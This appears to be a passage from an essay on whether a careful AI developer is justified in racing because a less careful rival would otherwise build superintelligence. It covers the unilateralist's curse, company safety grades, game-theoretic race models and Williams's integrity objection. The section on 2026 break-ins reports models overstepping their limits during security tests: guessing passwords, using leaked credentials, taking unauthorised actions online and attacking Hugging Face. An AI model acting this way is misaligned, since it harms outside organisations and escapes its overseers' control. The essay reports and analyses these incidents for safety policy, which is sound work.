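Suppose five developers must each decide whether an unsafe superintelligence is safe enough to empower. All of them study the evidence honestly, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one empowers it. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65 per cent.

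Nobody in this model is selfish, and the errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The average of the five estimates might be accurate, but the highest one determines what happens. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

The 41 per cent figure assumes that the developers make mistakes independently, but they read the same research and hire one another's staff. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 10 per cent, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

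The model also assumes that it makes no difference who acts, which supporters of the replacement argument deny. If the developers most likely to overlook a danger are also the worst at handling it, the calculation understates the problem. Premise 2 has some support, because a developer that goes ahead while others hold back is likely to be unusually optimistic. But the same reasoning applies to a careful developer that is about to go first.

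#### Decisive acts meant to prevent disaster

The curse applies equally to drastic protective measures. Suppose each of five developers could use its AI to disable the data centres of a rival it considers reckless. Each has to estimate how dangerous the rival is and how safely its own system would carry out the attack. The developer that attacks will tend to be one that has overestimated the danger from the rival or underestimated the danger from its own system. If the attack would do more harm than good and each developer has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one attacks is again 41 per cent.

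Bostrom and colleagues recommend that an actor ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour. In an invented case, an attack is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each of five developers independently judges it correctly nine times in ten. If three favour it and two oppose it, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is beneficial, but if only one favours it, they are 729 to 1 that it is harmful. Shared sources of error would make both results less extreme, but a lone supporter would still have good reason to doubt its judgement.

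Followers of the replacement argument accept more risk as the number of rivals grows, because someone else is more likely to act. Bostrom and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, that each additional actor is a reason to demand stronger evidence. In one of their calculations, where the typical error in an estimate is 1, a single actor should go ahead if it estimates the action's value to be above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four.

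The developers could also pool their evidence or decide by majority vote. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until scientists could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

Agreements of this kind are subject to the curse in reverse, because a single developer can block them. If a joint pause needs all five developers and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one blocks it is 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

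#### Whether acting alone has usually been bad

Bostrom and colleagues mention Rotblat as a possible historical example. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. Other scientists may have kept the same secret. After the war began he confided in colleagues, which by this account started the British bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues do not say that he was wrong to confide in them.

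Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history may not favour their advice. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of the people who could have done so presumably thought it would do no good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its objection on their admission about history.

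The record of mavericks is a weak guide to superintelligence, because a country can recover from a bad leak but may not recover from empowering an unsafe system. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the better objection that the unilateralist's curse does not affect every group whose members can act alone, since actors who know how fallible they are can correct for it. AI developers may not make that correction, however, and the replacement argument gives them a reason not to.

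### Ratings of company safety practice

Having outsiders judge how careful developers are avoids some of the problems with self-assessment. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute averaged the grades into scores from 0 to 4.3. One of the six areas, existential safety, covers plans and research for keeping very powerful AI under control.

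| Company | Base | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
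| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

The large gap between the top three and the rest suggests that companies differ in how careful they are. But the differences do not follow national lines, since two Chinese companies scored higher than xAI. The ranking is also unstable. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh.

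The top three are much closer to one another. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are about equally careful, a race among them does not meet premise 2, and the waiting test favours holding back.

The grades measure openness as well as care. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies report about themselves. Five companies answered its survey, and Z.ai was the only Chinese one. Some indicators, such as whether a company took part in the survey or endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, also reflect the institute's own priorities. A secretive company could therefore be safer than its grade suggests. The index also leaves out Moonshot AI, which may be the rival that American developers have most reason to watch.

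The best grade in existential safety, the area that matters most here, is D+. The reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". Being the most careful of the nine would not make Anthropic careful enough to empower a superintelligence.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that voluntary safeguards are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable. When a company drops a precaution because its rivals might not take it, it reduces the difference in care that was supposed to justify staying in the race.

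### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, four leading companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) traces a set of these incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a single testing company, Irregular. Irregular's test systems had live internet access when they should not have, and the company later said that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue. Constantin concludes that the main failure was in managing a supplier, rather than four companies separately losing control of their models.

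The models' behaviour still matters. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes a May exercise in which Google's Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in two others. It stopped once it recognised that it had entered real companies' systems.

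Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude had entered outside organisations' systems through Irregular's tests. The company had told the model it was in a simulation, but Anthropic only partly blamed the faulty set-up. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes it admitting two alignment problems: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

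Two other cases did not involve Irregular's mistake. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI at first treated its agents' attack on Hugging Face mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes the attack to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and calls it the most severe activity of this kind the company has found.

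On the companies' own accounts, Gemini behaved better than Claude in Irregular's tests, although Google ranks below Anthropic in the index. Anthropic was more open about its incidents. Irregular told the companies concerned in late July, and Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July. Google confirmed its own on 18 September, and *The Wall Street Journal* was first to report them. There were too few incidents to support a firm ranking, and the tests may have differed, but the results do undermine any claim that only one leading company has the problem under control.

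None of these cases involves a Chinese developer. That is little evidence that Chinese models are safer, because the Irregular fault could affect only companies whose models Irregular tested, and a company that searches less thoroughly for such incidents will find fewer to disclose.

The responses are also some evidence of care. Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models, resumed them under new rules, and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. It also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation, and Anthropic staff may share confidential information as part of it. METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links to its findings. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI was introducing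 a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

### Commercial interest

A company that thinks it is the most careful developer usually also profits from staying in the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere and probably less bad than his competitors. But he argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals for slowing AI all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

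A modest bias can change the decision even if no one lies. In the two-company example, each company thought its own risk was 20 per cent when it was really 30. If the rival's risk really were 40 per cent, a company using the 20 per cent figure would go first if it thought the rival was more than about 43 per cent likely to go ahead. With the correct figure, that threshold would be about 71 per cent. A company that put the likelihood at 60 per cent would therefore go first when it should have waited.

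A company's claim can be true even if it has a commercial motive for making it, and its rivals have similar motives. The institute chose the index's reviewers partly because they had no conflicts of interest, and they also put Anthropic first. That supports the company's claim to be more careful than the others, but not a claim that its systems are safe enough.

Amodei's more direct answer is that every frontier company should give independent evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as an employee, so that they can report incidents and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the other companies, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

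Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators would stay independent if they worked beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay, since many would end up applying for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

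Voluntary access still provides better evidence than a company's word, because evaluators may find and publish things the company would have missed or played down. Evaluators inside Anthropic can find out whether it keeps its promises, but premise 2 compares Anthropic with its rivals, so evaluators would need similar access to the rivals to judge whether those companies would do worse.

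## How one side's restraint changes what the other side does

The test for when to wait used one number, *h*, for the chance that the rival goes ahead during the wait. That chance can depend on what the developer does, although the replacement argument usually treats it as fixed. A rival may hurry because it sees a competitor racing, or slow down because it sees one stop. A careful developer therefore needs to estimate both how likely the rival is to go ahead if the developer races and how likely if the developer holds back. If these two estimates are far apart, holding back is itself a way to influence the rival.

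### Two payoff tables

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes a common reading of the replacement argument as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) represent the case for racing with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

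| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A has no reason to hold back even if it firmly believes that B will.

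A stag hunt is different. It is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. In this invented example, a country gains less from racing than before, whether it races alone or both countries race.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by copying B. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should hold back if *p* is greater than 1/2. Two countries with these payoffs might both hold back or might both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

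Dasdan (2026) recounts in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that the political scientist Robert Jervis described arms build-ups in both ways. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", which resembles the stag hunt. Supporters of a US race assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman reply that, on the same assumptions, a race could lead to a great-power war or to loss of control over the technology. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that adding such shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

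If A holds back first and B can see it, B's incentives depend on which game they are playing. In the stag hunt, B gets 3 by also holding back and 2 by racing, so it has a selfish reason to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. A selfish B would hold back only if it expected to lose later by racing, for example because A would start racing again. Dasdan notes that cooperation can last in repeated play if the players are patient enough and can detect and punish cheating well enough.

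### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how rivals affect each other's caution. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

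A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if a disaster happens. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and *μ*, so a large *μ* means capability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

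*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent.

Most surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. The following chances of disaster come from the model's formulas with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
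|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead when it learns a rival is close behind. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so a small lead means little safety. This supports Decker's claim that companies need a lead before they can be careful.

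There are exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. More teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that commits to full safety before its rival chooses, but their assumptions imply what would happen. Take the two teams that each chose a safety level of 0.5. If one secretly moves to full safety, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 12.5 per cent, while the risk of disaster falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent. If the other team sees the commitment before choosing, its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it is now likely to win and so gains less from extra speed and loses more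 from an accident. The risk of disaster then falls to about 12 per cent, and the committed team still wins a third of the time.

In this example, the careful team does better by committing itself openly (an expected payoff of 0.33) than by joining the race to cut safety (0.25). So information about precautions can make a race safer, even though information about capabilities can make it more dangerous. But this works only if the rival believes the commitment and the careful team keeps it once the rival has relaxed.

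### Whether racing is the best response

#### Lowering the payoffs from racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept many of the assumptions behind the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They argue that a race would still be against a country's own interests. They start with the prisoner's dilemma above and change two of its payoffs.

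The dangers of racing lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. Even if engineers could align AI systems, an obedient system might help a small group seize power, or a losing country might start a war to stop the winner. Racing leaves less time to establish laws and treaties against such dangers. It also undermines technical safety work, because a test for dangerous behaviour is of little use to a developer that cannot stop when a system fails it.

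They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. A country might have to be many steps ahead of its rivals to dominate them, and before it got that far, the rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

With these changes, a country whose opponent holds back gets 3 whether it races or holds back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never the worse choice, because it gives 1 instead of 0 against an opponent that races. A country with any doubt about its opponent should therefore still race, if its choice does not affect what the opponent does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, but here a small change to one payoff alters the order. If racing while the other holds back gave 2.9, the table would be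 a stag hunt, and if it gave 3.1, the table would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

Their case therefore depends on their other argument, that a country can make its opponent race by racing itself, because the opponent may conclude that it has to race to avoid domination or that mutual restraint is impossible. Under their final payoffs, if the opponent has a 50 per cent chance of holding back whatever the country does, racing is worth 2 and holding back 1.5. If the opponent instead has a 70 per cent chance of holding back when the country holds back, but only a 20 per cent chance when the country races, holding back is worth 2.1 and racing 1.4.

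Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about an opponent that will race no matter what, because they think no one can be certain that an opponent will. In July 2025, they argued that countries were not yet racing to AGI, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between leading labs and countries. In 2026, American officials insisted on staying ahead of China, which makes it harder to maintain that countries aren't racing but doesn't show that China would race regardless of what the United States did.

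#### How bad an accident would be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) how much a state must fear losing control of a superintelligence before a moratorium serves its own interests. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes maximum precautions and causes no catastrophe. It is less likely to win, but it can still win later.

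Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose system stays under control is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state. If the winner takes everything, *W* is 1 and defeat is worth 0. In that case, someone who thinks catastrophe is hardly worse than defeat would put *C* close to zero, while someone who fears extinction far more than defeat might put it at 10 or higher.

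For two states with equal capability, a joint pause is stable when *C* is at least

*W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*)) / (2(1 − *s*)) − 1

and joint racing stops being stable when *C* rises above

*sW*(*e*^*B* − 1) / (2(1 − *s*)) − 1

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *s* is the safety level of a state that races, 0.85. *B* measures how much racing improves a state's chance of winning and equals (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* is uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence.

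| *W* | *σ* | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two limits, the states are in a stag hunt, where mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. A smaller prize for winning lowers both limits. So does more uncertainty, because a state is less sure of gaining anything by racing.

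The result changes when one state has a lead. Suppose *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1, and one state would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both made the same choice. If *C* is 2, the leader does best to pause whatever the follower does, while the follower does best to race. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". The leader still wins about 62 per cent of the time, so its pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 per cent. If *C* is 5, the follower pauses too once the leader does. When the two states are equal, a pause by just one lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the state that races usually wins.

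Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. Both documents show concern about accidents, but a government can worry about accidents and still worry more about losing. The model also ends as soon as one state wins, so it leaves out the danger from a loser that keeps building.

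### Two firms and a safety threshold

In a real race, developers can change speed and respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed). A firm that pauses can restart, whereas stopping was final in their earlier *Racing to Ruin*. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1.

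A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the safety threshold, the highest level that current safety knowledge can handle. It could then happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. A pacing firm keeps level with the threshold, so it develops at speed *g*. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability, at rate *α*, and shrink as its rival's capability grows, at the lower rate *β*.

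The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number measuring how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1.

| Effective hazard | General condition | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Joint racing, but not pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Between the two limits | Either pacing or joint racing |
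| Above 1 | Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not constant racing by both |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth both firms get from racing together instead of pacing. If the danger is below this limit, even firms that could trust each other would prefer to race. If the firms also care little enough about distant profits, joint racing is certain to be the only equilibrium. The upper limit is what a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the danger is above this limit, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if the rival never does.

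The value of slowing down can depend on what the rival plans to do. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that slows to the safe pace while its rival catches up. If the rival adopts the safe pace too, both stay safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, and ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had never slowed. Two firms can sustain the safe pace if each keeps to it for as long as the other does and races otherwise.

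Pacing becomes harder if the firms put it off too long. Once capability is far enough above the threshold, a leader would have to wait so long for safety knowledge to catch up that it would prefer to keep racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms then give up less growth by pacing.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm's progress stays hidden for six months, until it deploys a model. With *g* at 0.5, the firm could race for those six months and gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival could respond. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

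The apparent conflict with the finding that information makes races more dangerous comes from how the two models let developers use information. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its precautions once, so it can use what it knows about its rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also use information to respond when the other cheats, which gives both firms a reason not to cheat.

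But faster information does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found that a firm that can quickly confirm its rival has stopped may be tempted to let the rival stop first. Each firm in their model may also suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational.

### A leader that slows while a follower races

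The replacement argument is usually about a rival that will not slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this case with a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through what it learns from the leader, called diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it adds less as the follower gets closer.

In an invented example, the leader is 60 units ahead, and both countries advance by 10 units a month. The follower gets 2 of its units from its own research and 8 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower would need six months at its current speed to catch up. But there is less and less left to copy, so it actually needs about 12. Gan's formula for the catch-up time is

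*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, here 8/60, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, here 4. If the follower did all 10 units of work itself, it would catch up in six months.

#### Keeping the lead

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which is 2 units a month in the example. If the leader moves at 4 units a month, its lead shrinks towards 15 units and stays there. If it moves at 1 unit a month, the follower overtakes it after about 16 months. Even a leader that stays ahead can't pause for as long later, because with a 15-unit lead it could stop completely for only about five months before the follower caught up.

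In Gan's main scenario, the leader normally spends half its computing power on making its AI more capable. It could cut this share to about 0.85 per cent and still finish first, because the follower's own research runs at only about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. But the result depends on diffusion, the progress the follower makes by copying the leader. Gan did not measure diffusion. He took a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated that diffusion must supply about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If Chinese companies copy less than that, an American pause could safely last only a little longer than the lead.

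#### The follower's own system

The follower's system could cause a catastrophe even if the leader stays ahead. Gan assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as a leader working at full speed. He estimates the chance of a global catastrophe in two scenarios. In the first, all danger ends when one country completes its development, perhaps because it uses its AI to prevent the other's from doing harm. In the second, both countries continue until they finish.

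| Leader's policy while the follower races | Danger ends at first finish | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with research effort moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with all computing power used for customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of computing power on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% on capability and 25% on safety | 67% | 67% |
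| A cap on the leader's monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

These figures come from a deliberately alarming scenario, in which a leader developing at full speed with no rival would have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The comparisons between the figures are more useful than their absolute values. A pause helps far more when the leader spends it on safety research than when the leader only serves customers.

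The cap on monthly risk supports the replacement argument most strongly. It would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent if there were no follower, but it raises the chance from 80 to 97 per cent when a follower is racing. The cap slows the leader mainly near the end, when its AI is most capable and dangerous, and this gives the follower time to reach a similarly dangerous level. A cautious rule can therefore make the world less safe even if the leader follows it perfectly and never loses its lead.

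The leader's 12-month pause seems very effective under the first rule, lowering the risk from 80 to 29 per cent, but under the second rule the risk is still 94 per cent. The pause gives the leader time to make its own system safer, so it protects the world from the follower's system only if finishing first stops the follower. The case for a long pause by the leader alone therefore relies on the same assumption as premise 3 of the replacement argument.

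Sharing safety research would reduce that reliance. When both countries finish, the risk after the leader's pause falls from 94 to 62 per cent if the follower learns about safety as fast as a leader working at full speed. It falls to 47 per cent if the follower keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

#### When both sides agree to stop

Gan also considers a joint pause. He gives each country an invented payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, 1 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma. But if one country catches the other cheating in time, it can resume development, and the cheat gets only 1. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time makes cheating no better than complying. Monitoring can therefore remove the incentive to cheat even if it usually fails, although a country that cheats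 anyway would succeed about two times in three.

This protection weakens as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding computers, so a follower that cheats can catch up faster. In Gan's scenario, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Detecting cheating in time therefore costs more as the pause continues, and after almost 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and learned nothing from the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the same monitoring costs the agreement would never work.

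The threat to resume also has to be believable. In Gan's main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is so high that a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather keep waiting than race, so the follower could cheat without fear of a response. The leader would carry out its threat only after about six months of safety research during the pause had made racing safe enough. A very high risk of catastrophe can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce, even though it gives both countries more reason to want one.

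### The prize for winning and the harm from an accident

The models disagree about lone restraint largely because they make different assumptions about what the winner gets and whose accident matters.

| Model | Prize for winning | Whose accident counts | Effect of lone restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Larger when enmity is higher | The winner's | Small if hidden, large if the rival sees it first |
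| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 or 4 for racing alone, against 0 for the other side | Included in the payoffs | Worthwhile if it makes the rival less likely to race |
| Roussel and colleagues | Set by *W*, at most everything | The winner's | Lowers the risk, mostly if the leader pauses |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Higher profits until a disaster | The more advanced firm's | Pays if the rival follows or the danger is high |
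| Gan | Lasting control | Either country's | Large only if finishing first ends the rival's danger |

If only the winner can cause an accident, a careful leader that still wins removes the danger completely. This assumption overstates the benefit of one side's restraint if the loser goes on to build its own superintelligence. But under the same assumption, the careful side's precautions have no effect on the risk if it falls behind.

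Assumptions about how bad defeat would be matter just as much. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a rival's success is never worse than a disaster, and that the two are equally bad at the highest level of enmity. Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to be many times worse than defeat, which is why a joint pause can be stable in their model even when the winner takes everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a country a payoff of 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back, so defeat is worse than a very dangerous race, though they acknowledge that extinction may be much worse than defeat. If the payoff when both race were below 0, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival were certain to race.

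### What makes lone restraint useless, useful or harmful

A developer achieves almost nothing by holding back alone if its rival is equally advanced, learns little from it and would race regardless. A single American company with close competitors at home may often be in this position, which is easy to miss because all but one of these models have only two players. The models fit the United States and China better, because China is further behind and may depend partly on copying.

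Restraint can do harm if the leader slows down late and a less careful follower's own system is a separate source of danger, or if the leader gives up its position to a rival that would be more reckless in the lead. Restraint is useful if the leader's progress creates the danger or supplies the follower with ideas, or if the rival can see the restraint and would rather join than race alone. The leader does not need to be certain that the rival will join, but it needs some reason to think that its own choice makes a difference.

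Researchers can check some of these assumptions. They could roughly measure diffusion by comparing how fast followers improve after a leader publishes its methods with how fast they improve after it keeps a model private. Evaluators inside companies could record how long new capabilities stay hidden and report how much computing power each company uses for safety, although so far they have much better access to American companies than to Chinese ones.

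It is hard to tell how much a government fears defeat compared with an accident, because a government that wants to race has reasons to exaggerate the danger of losing and one that wants a treaty has reasons to play it down. Its actions are better evidence than its statements. A government that accepts inspections or pays for safety research that its rivals can use is probably not in a prisoner's dilemma, or at least does not think it is.

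Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe in advance, or test whether the first country to build a superintelligence could stop the second from causing one. In Gan's scenario, the risk after the leader's pause is either 29 or 94 per cent, depending only on whether the first country is assumed to have that ability.

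## Is leaving it to a rival as bad as doing it yourself?

In the waiting test and most models of racing, a catastrophe is equally bad whether it comes from the rival's system or the careful developer's own. It counts as much against holding back in the first case as it does against acting in the second. This equal weighting is premise 5 of the replacement argument, and consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, accept it. Many other people think we are responsible for our own acts in a way that we are not responsible for other people's.

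### George and the weapons job

The British philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known case against premise 5 in 1973. *Against Utilitarianism* describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health and small children, and he cannot find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist says that if George refuses, the laboratory will continue and the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

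In a second case, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let the others go if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty.

Under utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains that Williams objects to how utilitarians reach these answers, not necessarily to the answers themselves. They hold George as responsible for what his replacement would do as for what he does himself, which Williams calls negative responsibility. He thinks this is incompatible with integrity, in the sense of living by the projects and commitments that matter most to you. George is committed to having no part in chemical warfare. A utilitarian asks him to give that commitment no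 more weight than anyone else's concerns, and Williams thinks someone who could do so would not really be committed.

Utilitarians answer that George should also ask whether his commitments are worth having, and they think only the consequences can settle that. They can add that the job might make him miserable or set a bad example. Williams thinks neither point helps much. If taking the job is best, George's guilt is irrational from a utilitarian point of view and should count for little. He is also too obscure to set an example, and other chemists have probably made up their minds already.

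AI researchers are less obscure. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of rushing recklessly to build self-improving superintelligence, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings. But this time important staff who were staying at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe, Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). So a resignation can lead colleagues who stay to support the warning publicly, though there is no sign that this one slowed anybody down.

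Integrity is an uncertain guide for AI developers. A researcher most deeply committed to protecting people from dangerous AI might feel bound to stay at a frontier company, while one committed to never building it would feel bound to leave. Williams offers them little advice beyond consulting their commitments.

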